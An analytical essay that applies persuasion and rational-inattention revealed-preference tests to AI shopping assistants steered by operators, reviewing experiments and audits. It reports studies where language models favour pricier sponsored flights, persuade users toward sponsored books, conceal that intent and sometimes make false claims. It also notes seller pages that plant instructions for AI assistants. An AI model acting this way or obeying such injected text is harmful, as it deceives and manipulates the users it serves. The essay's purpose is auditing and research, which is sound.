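Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, gave senders much more freedom. They had 384 students play 25 paid rounds each. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. Senders used sliders to set the probability of each message for each colour of ball. In some sessions they could send any message, while in others they could withhold the colour but not misstate it.

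Fréchette and colleagues measured how much the student senders revealed, using the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make. When senders had full commitment, this correlation should have been 0.50 whether they could send any message or could not misstate the colour. They revealed too little under the first rule (0.34) and too much under the second (0.77).

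Senders differed widely around these averages. In the sessions where senders could say anything and their committed strategy applied with 80% probability, about 46% of the strategies were close to the theoretical optimum. Another 30% sent "red" whatever the colour of the ball, which tells the receiver nothing. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*, because these senders used their commitment stage as if they had no power to commit. When the rules forbid misstatement, the same blindness leads a sender to reveal nearly everything. A purely selfish sender can therefore leave a record that looks honest.

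Most receivers had their own threshold, and few behaved exactly like Bayesians, so as a group they responded gradually to stronger evidence. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that the best reply to these receivers, under full commitment and with no restriction on messages, would have produced a correlation of 0.60. That corresponds to a belief of about 0.57 after a red message, compared with the theoretical optimum of 0.50. An operator who persuades well would leave a similar margin when facing an assistant that responds gradually, and would therefore fail the exact test for transparent motives.

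Other experiments are more favourable to the theory. *Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) found that people did better by persuading others than by paying them. According to Fréchette and colleagues, the average strategy in that study was close to equilibrium, although its simple design built some of the equilibrium behaviour into the task. Ziegler studied how people persuade an audience in a setting where theory predicts that public messages work less well than private ones. Public messages worked just as well, and senders responded by using them more often, so they seem to have followed what worked in practice.

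Well-meaning senders also make mistakes. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) studied senders whose interests matched the receiver's but who faced a wary receiver. Most communicated sub-optimally, many of them with a strategy that would have been right only if the receiver weren't wary. Prompting them to consider how receivers would respond reduced the error. An operator can therefore fail the test through clumsiness whether or not it means well, so a failure is weak evidence about its motives.

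Operators have advantages over students in a laboratory. They can compare sales under several ranking rules over thousands of queries, which is roughly the feedback that helped Nguyen's participants. They may also be able to use software to find a persuasive strategy. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) presents a solver that uses language models to look for such strategies in ordinary text, such as how much detail a recommendation letter should give about a student. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark for models in the sender's role. If such tools work well, optimal persuasion will be a more reasonable assumption for a large operator than for a student in a laboratory, but it would still have to be checked against the operator's actual incentives and data.

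### Evidence from a real market

There is little field evidence on whether senders optimise. In *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, Vatter (2025) notes that empirical economists have mostly measured the effects of disclosure, for example in schools, hospitals and nursing homes, and have only recently connected this work to the theory of how to design disclosure. Vatter makes this connection for the quality scores of Medicare Advantage, the private health plans available to Americans on Medicare.

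Vatter finds that a simple redesign of the scores would raise total welfare by 3.7 monthly premiums, so the existing scores did not maximise total welfare. Their designer may have had another aim or may have designed them badly, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. The study also doesn't test for persuasion as Mensch proposes. It assumes a functional form for the optimisation problem, estimates the parameters, and considers only scores that divide quality into ordered bands.

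Vatter finds that more than half of the welfare gain comes from the effect of the scores on the quality that insurers choose to provide, and that a simple pass-or-fail certificate achieves 98% of the welfare of the best design. Insurers then aim for the quality that earns the certificate, and Vatter concludes that this is why scores can do better than full information. In the running example, the share of users whom S fits is fixed, so a benevolent operator has no reason to hide anything. Where sellers adjust their products to the operator's rules, a benevolent operator may have a reason to hide information, so coarse information is weaker evidence that the operator was working against its users.

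## Could selective reading explain the same choices?

No optimal persuader would produce the record seen in the compatibility check, but an assistant that skims could. Suppose the operator passes on all 40 reviews of S and the full specifications, but the assistant gives most of them little weight because close reading takes effort. It would miss some users whom S fits and wrongly judge that S fits some others, even though the operator had withheld nothing.

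The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims pioneered, treats this selectiveness as a choice. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, ask to what extent apparent mistakes reflect irrationality rather than a sensible trade-off between the cost of information and its benefit. Their test for such a trade-off uses the same kind of data as Mensch's.

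### Paying for attention

A rationally inattentive chooser picks its own signal scheme to maximise

expected utility of its recommendations − cost of the information.

The cost can be anything that makes some information harder to get, such as reading time or computing power. Researchers often assume it is proportional to the average fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the probability that S fits, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 when the assistant is certain and highest when p is 0.5.

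Suppose the assistant loses about 0.228 units of utility for each unit of entropy. For 100 users, three of its options compare as follows.

| What the assistant learns | Value of recommendations | Cost of attention | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enough to reach a belief of 0.1 or 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Whether S fits, with certainty | 15 | 13.9 | 1.1 |

The middle option is the best possible scheme. Under this cost, the solution is a version of the logit model. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) also uses the logit model to connect the theory to language models. If κ is the cost of a unit of entropy, the probability of a fit must be e^(0.5/κ) times as high after S as after R, and the probability of no fit must be lower by the same factor. Here the factor is about 9, so the probability of a fit is 0.9 after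 S and 0.1 after R. The assistant recommends S to 25% of users, made up of 75% of those it fits and just under 4% of the others.

An operator that only wants to sell S gets 60 recommendations, each made when the assistant's belief that S fits the user is exactly 0.5. The information behind them is worth nothing to the users, so the assistant would have done without it at any positive cost, and selective reading can explain this record only if the information was free. But a small departure from the operator's optimum weakens the argument. If the assistant recommended S to 58 users, including all 30 whom it fits, its information would be worth 1, and selective reading could explain the record at any information cost up to 1.

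The assistant might also have adopted the operator's aim and chosen its own information to serve that aim. Mensch rules out a similar explanation for the courtroom example. A judge with the prosecutor's preferences would convict every defendant, whatever the evidence and however hard it was to examine. The actual judge convicts only some, so her choices violate NIAS if we test them against the prosecutor's preferences. Likewise, an assistant that cared only about selling S would recommend it to all 100 users, not to 60.

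### Swapping information between tasks

The observer doesn't know what attention costs the assistant, but can still test the theory by comparing tasks. The cost belongs to the information, so a given signal scheme costs the same in every task. Suppose the assistant chose one scheme for task A and another for task B. If both choices were optimal, then

- in task A, the value of A's scheme minus its cost is at least the value of B's scheme minus its cost;
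- in task B, the value of B's scheme minus its cost is at least the value of A's scheme minus its cost.

When we add the two inequalities, both costs appear on both sides and cancel:

value of A's scheme in A + value of B's scheme in B ≥ value of B's scheme in A + value of A's scheme in B.

The value of a scheme in a task is the expected utility of the best recommendations it allows there. Therefore, swapping the schemes must not raise total expected utility. The same must hold for longer cycles, in which A gets B's information, B gets C's, and C gets A's. Caplin and Dean call this condition *No Improving Attention Cycles*, or NIAC. Together with NIAS, it is necessary and sufficient for some attention cost to explain the data.

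*Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) treats the chooser's information as the counterpart of the basket of goods in Afriat's theorem, and relates NIAC to Afriat-type inequalities in which every weight λ equals 1.

With only one task, there is no information to swap between tasks, so every record that satisfies NIAS also satisfies NIAC. The observer can always suppose that the recorded information had no attention cost and that all other information had a prohibitively high one. The compatibility check is therefore consistent with costly attention, although it is not consistent with any optimal persuader. An observer with one menu cannot reject costly attention in favour of persuasion without grounds for restricting the cost.

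*Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti 2022) tests such a restriction. Under *posterior separability*, the cost of information is the average fall in some measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. Denti describes this assumption as nearly universal in the literature on rational inattention. His condition, *No Improving Posterior Cycles*, requires that reallocating individual beliefs between tasks, rather than whole signal schemes, never raises total expected utility if the beliefs in each task still average to the prior.

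The following example passes Caplin and Dean's test but fails Denti's. In the first task, the assistant learns for certain whether S fits each of 100 users. In a separate second task, it chooses between R and a product T, which also fits 30 in 100 users but is worth 1 to those it fits and -0.2 to the rest. The assistant reaches a belief of 0.1 that T fits for 50 users and recommends R to them. It reaches a belief of 0.5 for the other 50 and recommends T. Its recommendations are worth 15 in the first task and 20 in the second. If we swapped the two information schemes, they would be worth 0 and 30. The total would fall from 35 to 30, so NIAC holds.

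If the assistant instead learned the truth about 10 of the users for whom its belief that T fits is 0.1, it would find the one user whom T fits and gain 1. In exchange, it would stay at a belief of 0.1 about 10 users from the first task, one of whom S fits. It would then recommend R to all 10 and lose 0.5. Each belief would still occur as often as before across the two tasks, so under posterior separability the total cost would not change. Expected utility would rise by 0.5, because the assistant had removed its last doubts in the task where this was worth less.

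If choices fail Denti's condition, that might only mean that the cost of information is not posterior separable. Denti finds experimental situations in which posterior separability is not a compelling assumption, and proposes a more general cost.

### One record for each theory

Mensch points out that economists solve both the inattentive chooser's problem and the sender's problem by concavification. They concavify a different payoff in each. An inattentive chooser maximises its own utility minus the cost of attention, while a sender maximises its own utility from the receiver's choices. Mensch gives two examples to show that neither theory is a special case of the other.

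Selective reading can explain the record with a prior of 0.5 and beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8, which no sender that gains from persuasion would have produced. Mensch constructs an attention cost that does so. The chooser can move her belief anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 at no attention cost, but each step of 0.1 beyond that range has an attention cost of 0.5. With the utilities in his example, she gets 0.65 if she learns nothing and 0.675 from the recorded information. Perfect information would give her 1, but at an attention cost of 1.5. She therefore learns only what requires no attention cost, much like an assistant that reads the summary at the top of a page and skips the rest.

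The other example has two tasks. The prior probability of state 2 is 0.3 in both, and the chooser's utilities are:

| Task | Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ | 0.1 | -0.23 |
| A | a₂ | -0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | a₃ | 0.3 | -0.7 |
| B | a₄ | -0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and B | a₅ | 0 | 0 |

In task A, the chooser learns the state and picks a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2. In task B, she learns nothing and always picks a₃. At the prior, the best she can do in either task is 0, so the value of learning the state is simply the expected utility of choosing correctly:

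- in task A, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19;
- in task B, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.33.

She learned the state when that was worth 0.19 and stayed ignorant when it was worth 0.33. Swapping the information between the tasks would have raised her total payoff by 0.14. This violates NIAC, so no attention cost can explain her choices.

A sender's incentives can easily explain these choices. Suppose the sender gets 1 from a₁ in state 1 and -1 in state 2, 1 from a₃ in state 2 and nothing in state 1, 0.2 from a₅, and nothing from a₂ or a₄. In task A, it gets 0.7 by revealing the state and 0.4 by revealing nothing, and no other scheme gives it more than 0.7. In task B, it gets 0.3 by revealing nothing, because the chooser then picks a₃ even in state 2. The chooser would do better if the sender revealed the state in task B, but she would then pick a₃ only in state 1, and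 the sender would get nothing.

### What an observer would have to vary

Mensch's second example suggests that selective reading is a poor explanation if a shopping assistant's information gets worse when more is at stake for the user.

Suppose each recommendation matters twice as much to the user, so that S is worth 1 if it fits and -1 if it doesn't. If an inattentive assistant has a stable attention cost, NIAC implies that doubling the stakes can't make its information less valuable per unit of stakes. With the entropy cost, its information becomes much better: its beliefs that S fits move from 0.1 and 0.9 to about 0.01 and 0.99, and it recommends S to 97% of the users S fits, up from 75%.

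Doubling the stakes doesn't change the assistant's threshold, so an operator that cares only about sales has no reason to change its scheme. The assistant still recommends S to 60 users, and S doesn't fit half of them.

An improvement doesn't rule out steering, however. Suppose an operator counts users' losses in full but earns a commission of 0.6. If a bad recommendation costs the user 0.5, the commission outweighs the loss, and the operator pools suitable and unsuitable users. If it costs the user 1, the loss outweighs the commission, and the operator reveals everything. A lack of improvement doesn't prove steering either, because the assistant's capacity for attention may be fixed regardless of the stakes. Only a decline would rule out every explanation based on a stable attention cost.

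Higher stakes often mean a higher price, and commissions tend to rise with the price. Persuasion would then be an obvious explanation for a decline, but the observer couldn't use an improvement or a lack of change to test the assumption that the operator cares only about sales. That test requires the commission to stay fixed while the stakes change.

A cleaner test would compare the same products before and after the commission ends. An operator that cared only about the commission would then have no reason to keep showing material selectively, while an assistant that chooses what to read in the user's interest would have no reason to change its reading. The comparison assumes that the assistant, the documents and the mix of users otherwise stay the same.

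Varying the share of suitable users would be much less useful. If S fits 20 users in 100 instead of 30, the inattentive assistant with the entropy cost still reaches beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9, and only how often it reaches each one changes. The operator's best scheme also still produces beliefs of 0 and 0.5, but gets 40 recommendations instead of 60. Mensch shows that optimal persuasion has this stability over a range of priors, although economists had identified it as a mark of entropy costs.

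People seem to respond to stakes, since Dean and Neligh's participants judged the red and blue balls more accurately when the reward was higher. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes these participants' choices as broadly consistent with optimal information acquisition, without assuming a particular form of information cost.

### A pneumonia detector that learned selectively

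Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tested whether a neural network also learns this way. They used CheXNeXt, a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays, and limited it to pneumonia. They had 112,120 X-rays, about 1.3% of which were labeled as pneumonia.

To vary the stakes, Caplin and colleagues changed the *loss function*, the penalty that training tries to minimise, and treated its negative as the network's known utility. The network gives each X-ray a confidence score a between 0 and 1. Its loss is −β ln a if the label is pneumonia and −(1 − β) ln(1 − a) if it isn't, so a higher β raises the penalty for missed cases relative to false alarms. They set β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. In the appendix they report 480 trained networks for each value, but in a footnote on computing time they report 400 runs. For each X-ray, they averaged the scores of the 96 networks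 that had it in their test data.

NIAS requires each score to be the best one given how often pneumonia occurs among X-rays with that score. With a weight of 0.99, for example, an X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.99, and one with the average chance of 1.3% should get about 0.56. The scores followed this pattern closely at all three weights.

Caplin and colleagues then tested whether training picks the best option from a fixed set of ways to read X-rays. If it did, the networks trained with a given weight should have the lowest loss at that weight, because training could have selected any other network's method. The table shows the losses, multiplied by 100, after adjusting the scores to suit each weight.

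| Weight used to measure the loss | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The networks trained with 0.7 did best in every row, even at the weight of 0.99. The differences are small, but Caplin and colleagues reject the fixed-set model with a p-value of 0.001.

Costly learning allows this pattern, because what the network learned at 0.7 may have been harder to learn. The model only requires that no cycle of swaps lower the total loss. The networks trained with 0.7 and 0.99 have a combined loss of 3.750 + 1.370 = 5.120 at their own weights. If each were evaluated at the other's weight, the total would be 3.762 + 1.365 = 5.127, so the condition holds for this pair.

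The condition holds only narrowly for the weights 0.7 and 0.9. In units of 0.00001, swapping the two sets of networks would add 2.548 to one loss and subtract 2.529 from the other, a net increase of 0.019. Caplin and colleagues did not reject costly learning, but when they resampled their data, only 53% of the samples satisfied the condition exactly. They reply that the test had power, since any other assignment of the three sets of networks to the three weights would have failed outright. This is a fair defence of the test, but the evidence for costly learning is still weaker than the evidence against a fixed set.

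The algorithm implicitly assigns these costs to different ways of learning, and they needn't correspond to electricity or computing time. Caplin and colleagues call them "pseudo-costs" and connect them to research on *implicit regularisation*, the idea that training acts as if the loss contained an extra penalty on complicated solutions.

This experiment makes selective reading a more plausible explanation for an assistant's choices. The network had complete X-rays and no sender, yet it learned selectively in a way that a hidden cost can explain. But the selection happened during training, and each change in stakes required training new networks. A deployed assistant usually keeps the same weights whether it is recommending a phone charger or a mortgage, and the experiment doesn't show that it would read a document more closely when more is at stake.

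### Early evidence on language models

Caplin and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work in which the analyst did not know the network's utility. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) found that 200 image classifiers satisfied the conditions for rational inattention by a large margin. The fitted model also predicted how well networks would classify images under other training settings, with over 94% accuracy.

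In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) applied the same method to language models. In one example, an agent built on the model LLaMA sorted texts into six levels of hate speech, giving 200 pairs of a text's true level and the level the agent chose. The utilities that best fitted these data were highest for correct answers, especially for the most toxic texts. In another example, GPT-4o-mini read product reviews and judged whether the reviewer would recommend the product, whether they found it durable and whether it met their expectations. Jain and Krishnamurthy treated each star rating as a separate environment. The fitted utilities differed little between good and bad products in the one-star reviews, and differed more at higher ratings.

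They conclude that agents based on language models act as rationally inattentive Bayesian decision makers, but this early evidence doesn't establish that. The observer in their test can choose utilities to fit the data, and can choose different ones for each environment. NIAS then rules out almost nothing, because if different answers go with different mixes of states, some utility function always makes each answer the best one where it occurs. NIAC also becomes much weaker, because an apparent gain from swapping information can disappear when the utility changes with the environment. A sharper test would fix the utility in advance and vary only the stakes.

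Jain and Krishnamurthy motivate their model partly by comparing rational inattention to *self-attention*, which gives different weights to different parts of a language model's input. But a standard model processes every passage whatever its weight, so a low weight alone saves no computation. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* develops the connection mathematically, but it doesn't test whether a model's choices satisfy NIAC.

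*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in tests of other kinds of rationality, language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. An observer comparing an assistant across tasks therefore has to keep the wording and the model version fixed, or a change in either could be mistaken for a change in attention.

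Agents that decide whether to look something up make a better test, because the experimenter can set how much reward they give up by doing so. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a model either answers a factual question directly or retrieves a document first. A correct answer earns 1 without retrieval and a smaller amount γ with it. If γ is 0.8 and the model would be right 90% of the time after retrieval, retrieving earns 0.72 on average, so the model should retrieve only if it has less than a 72% chance of being right without the document. An experimenter could vary γ and the value of a correct answer separately to see whether the information the model gathers changes as selective reading predicts.

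Some agents may need a dedicated method to respond to stakes at all. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should ask the user a clarifying question. It reports that existing methods either rely on confidence thresholds that need tuning for each task or don't account for how much is at stake. Its own method weighs the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including online shopping. If an assistant lacks such a method, its questions may not become more thorough as the stakes rise, even if its operator has hidden nothing.

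Jain and Krishnamurthy note that a model's responses get worse as its context grows, and that longer inputs require more computation. Whether overlooking information in a long document behaves like a cost of attention depends on how the model responds to incentives. If a model overlooks a review on page 30 of its context when choosing a charger but finds it when choosing a car seat for a child, a cost of attention is a reasonable description. If it overlooks the review in both cases, it has a fixed blind spot. NIAC can't distinguish the two explanations, because a model with a fixed blind spot also passes. It uses the same information in both tasks, so swapping that information between them gains nothing.

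The test also assumes that attention takes the same effort in every task, so an observer shouldn't compare a task with 2 pages of material to one with 200. Even in documents of equal length, a review may be harder to find in some places than in others, and the operator usually controls where it goes. An operator that knows which parts of a long context its model tends to overlook can put the unfavourable reviews there and steer the assistant without removing any of them.

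## Do operators change information or instructions?

An operator can influence an assistant's information by burying bad reviews in a long document. It can also give the assistant an instruction, such as "always recommend S", in the system prompt. Bayesian persuasion covers the buried reviews but not the instruction, because the model fixes the receiver's utility and menu and lets the sender change only the evidence from which the receiver forms beliefs.

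### An order to recommend S

Suppose the assistant obeys the order for all 100 users. S fits 30 of them, so the revealed posterior after S is 0.3, the same as the prior and below the threshold of 0.5. The recommendations are worth 30 × 0.5 - 70 × 0.5 = -20 to the users, while R would have been worth 0. The record fails NIAS under the user's utility (whether that is the right utility is a separate question), so the observer must conclude that this is not Bayesian persuasion.

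That conclusion is correct, but it could badly mislead a regulator. The crudest possible steering gets the same result as an assistant that chooses by coin toss, while an operator that uses a careful filter to sell S to 60 users passes the test.

Obeying less often does not help an assistant that knows nothing about the user, because it then picks users for S at random, as the coin-tossing assistant does.

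Suppose instead that the assistant knows which users S fits, always recommends S to those 30 users, and follows the instruction for some of the other 70. The record still satisfies both conditions if the assistant follows the instruction for up to 30 of those 70 (about 43%), so a gentle suggestion to a well-informed assistant can leave the same record as a filter.

The operator can also vary the instruction from user to user. Its code could check whether S suits each user, then write "recommend S" for all 30 suitable users and 30 of the others, and "recommend R" for the remaining 40. If the assistant obeys, the record is identical to the one produced by the operator's best signal scheme. The theory treats such labels as evidence, but an assistant that would follow them regardless is treating them as instructions. The two kinds of assistant would behave differently only if the operator started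 writing "recommend S" for everyone. A rational assistant that knew about the change would go back to recommending R, while an obedient one would recommend S to all 100.

A pass therefore can't show that the operator used information.

### Retrieved material

Choosing which documents reach the assistant most closely matches the theory, because it changes the assistant's beliefs without changing its goal or the options it chooses from. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes a version in which the system adds sponsored text to the model's input between special tags. The tags identify the sponsored text so the model can discount it, but they don't show what the operator left out.

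Retrieved text can also contain instructions. A seller might add a line to its product page telling AI assistants to prefer its product, and the operator might pass it on without noticing. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish such outside interference from paid advertising and from platforms favouring their own products. They argue that the three have similar observable effects but different remedies: platform security for outside interference, disclosure for paid advertising and antitrust enforcement for self-preference. An observer who detects steering in a record therefore still doesn't know who did it.

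The sources an assistant retrieves also vary widely, for reasons that may have nothing to do with money. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) audited 1,536 answers to product questions. For the same question, the chat versions of ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of their displayed source domains. The overlap between a company's chat interface and its API, which software developers use, was only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. None of this is evidence of steering, but an auditor who tests an assistant through the API may not see the same information as users.

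### Ranking

The order of the options can convey information. An operator could carry out its best scheme by listing S first for those 60 users and second for the other 40. An assistant that knew this rule would learn from S's position exactly what it would have learned from the favourable material.

If the operator lists S first for everyone, the position carries no information about fit, and a Bayesian assistant would ignore it, but actual models often don't. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operate a screen as a person would, and found them highly susceptible to *nudges*, changes in presentation such as a preselected default. Reasoning before acting did not remove the effect, but it changed which nudges worked best. It helped mainly the flagship models resist defaults. Qiu and Mei also cite work showing that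 shopping agents favour certain positions on the page and products that the platform endorses.

An uninformed assistant that always picks the first option leaves the same record of choices as one following instructions. If the assistant has good information and the order of the options changes only some of its choices, its record may pass the revealed-preference test.

Ranking can also shorten the menu. If only the top five results fit in the model's input, an operator can remove a rival from the menu by moving it from fifth place to sixth.

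### System prompts

A system prompt can provide information ("S is waterproof"), change the assistant's aim ("prefer S"), or change its menu ("recommend only products from this list").

We can model "prefer S" as a bonus added to the assistant's utility from recommending S. A bonus of 0.1 lowers the threshold for recommending S from 0.5 to 0.4, so an operator that also filters the material can get the assistant to recommend S to 75 users instead of 60. The revealed posterior after S is 0.4. The record fails NIAS under the user's utility but passes it under the utility that includes the bonus.

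"S is the brand people trust" is harder to classify. It contains no instruction, and if every user's assistant receives it, it provides no evidence about whether S fits this user. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) call such a message *framing* in *Information Design with Large Language Models*. In their model, the sender chooses the framing before seeing the state, and it shifts the receiver's prior in a way that need not follow Bayes' rule. The receiver then uses Bayes' rule to update the shifted prior in response to signals. Their example is a clothing brand that uses the same slogan for every product but varies its discounts with quality, so the discounts give customers information about quality.

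Suppose the slogan raises the assistant's prior for S from 0.3 to 0.4. The operator can now show favourable material for all 30 suitable users and about 47 of the others (two thirds), and the assistant will still put the probability of a fit at 0.5. It recommends S to about 77 users, but S fits only 39% of them, so the record fails NIAS when the observer uses the true prior.

If the operator can't adjust the filter, the same slogan may have no effect. Under the original compatibility check, the assistant makes the same recommendations at any prior from about 0.22 to just under 0.73. At a slightly higher prior, it recommends S even after "no match", and sales jump from 35 to 100. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are a general feature when the signal scheme is fixed. They disappear when the sender chooses the framing and the scheme together.

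### Removing rivals

If the operator deletes R, the assistant can recommend only S. An observer who records the menu as {S} then has nothing to test, but one who believes R was available will see a revealed posterior of 0.3 and a failure of NIAS.

Some deletions are harder to catch. Suppose the shop also sells T, which has the same stakes as S and fits 60% of users, whether or not S fits them. Recommending T is worth 0.6 × 0.5 - 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average. While T is on the menu, the assistant should recommend S only if the probability that it fits is at least 0.6, and the operator's best scheme sells S to 50 users. If the operator removes T, the threshold returns to 0.5, the operator can sell S to 60 users, and users' total payoff falls from 10 to 0.

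The record on the menu {S, R} passes both conditions. It fails NIAS once the observer adds T, because the 60 users who got S would have gained 6 in total from getting T instead. An observer therefore needs to build the menu from the shop's catalogue or the wider market, since the operator's interests may already have shaped the list that reached the assistant.

| What the operator does | What it changes | S recommended to users it fits | S recommended to other users | Revealed posterior after S | Result |
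|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters material with its best scheme | Beliefs | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 0.5 | Passes both |
| Praises S to every assistant and adjusts the filter | Beliefs, partly by framing | 30 of 30 | 47 of 70 | 0.39 | Fails NIAS |
| Lists S first for an uninformed assistant that picks the first option | Presentation | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 0.3 | Fails NIAS |
| Orders the assistant to recommend S | Aim | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 0.3 | Fails NIAS |
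| Suggests S to a well-informed assistant that gives in for 20 users | Aim | 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 | 0.6 | Passes both |
| Removes R | Menu | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 0.3 | Fails NIAS only if the observer counts R as available |

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much the intervention changes the probability that the assistant recommends a product. This definition covers every row. Measuring this influence requires comparing the same assistant with and without the operator's layer.

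### How readily assistants follow a sponsor's suggestion

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction channel alone. Their system prompt made the model a flight-booking assistant and suggested that it favour certain airlines. The model was then given two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

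The assistant could see both prices, so the operator had hidden nothing relevant. If the user just wants the cheaper of two comparable flights, recommending the more expensive one even occasionally violates NIAS, because the assistant is not uncertain about which is cheaper.

In the shopping example, some users do need S. Suppose a model knows whom S fits, recommends it to all of them, and also recommends it to unsuitable users as often as it gave in with the flights. The revealed posterior after S would be 0.34 at Grok's rate and 0.46 at GPT-5.1's, so both would fail the test. It would be about 0.54 at Gemini's rate and 0.60 at Claude's, so both would pass. The test would therefore catch an operator only if its model complied often enough. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

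In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%.

This result helps to tell the channels apart. The request added no facts about the flights, so the models must already have had what they needed to recommend the cheaper one. But if an operator has filtered the information so that the assistant has seen only favourable material about S, a table will contain only that material, and S will still look like a reasonable choice. A large change after such a request therefore points to an instruction or to presentation. No change is less informative, since a model that follows instructions very closely might ignore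 the table.

Maier and colleagues also found that counting recommendations is error-prone. They used a second model to judge which flight each answer recommended, but at first gave it too little room to finish its reasoning. This produced a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, compared with the roughly 65% implied by the original results for GPT-3.5. An observer who made this mistake could easily have concluded that a heavily steered assistant was not being steered.

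### When the user is the one persuaded

So far the assistant has been the receiver, but when it talks to the user, it can also work for the sender. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows this in an experiment. 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books on display to be "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to an assistant built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

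| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and conceal its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

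Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. They scored accuracy as the share of a participant's named books that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Concealment made the bias harder to detect, but the model that concealed its persuasion sold about a third fewer sponsored books than the one that only tried to persuade.

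Placement alone had little effect here, and the difference between 22.4% and 26.8% was not statistically significant. The large increase came from the instruction to persuade. The models praised sponsored books and wrote more about them, and they added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Of the tactics, those caveats and flat descriptions best predicted the choice of a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each conversation.

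A fifth of the books on display were sponsored in every condition, so a record of which books the assistant listed would look the same whether it described them neutrally or pushed some of them hard. Because the influence was in the wording, an observer would have to record the user's choice, or at least which book the assistant recommended most strongly.

Testing the user's choices for persuasion would treat the user as the receiver and the operator and assistant together as the sender. The observer would then need to know each reader's utility for each book, which is much harder to specify than whether a charger fits a phone. The theory's other assumptions also fit less well, because most participants didn't know the sender's rule and the models occasionally made false claims about sponsored books.

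The group with the warning comes closest to a receiver who knows what the sender is doing. Sponsorship was random and so unrelated to a book's quality, which means a Bayesian reader would have discounted the extra praise. More than half still chose a sponsored book. Some may have had good reasons, since the model often linked the sponsored book to tastes they had described. But the drop from 61.2% was small and statistically insignificant, which suggests that most did not discount the praise much.

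It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and the groups the model had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as the rest. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in those groups.

The models in this experiment acted on a plain instruction. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* is closer to the theory because it gives the sending model the true state and both parties' utilities, then uses reinforcement learning to reward messages that leave the sender better off than if the receiver had kept its prior. An operator could combine the two approaches by instructing the assistant and giving the user selective information.

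### Advertising in assistants in 2026

Advertising in chatbots has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT advertisements reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, which was expanding to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

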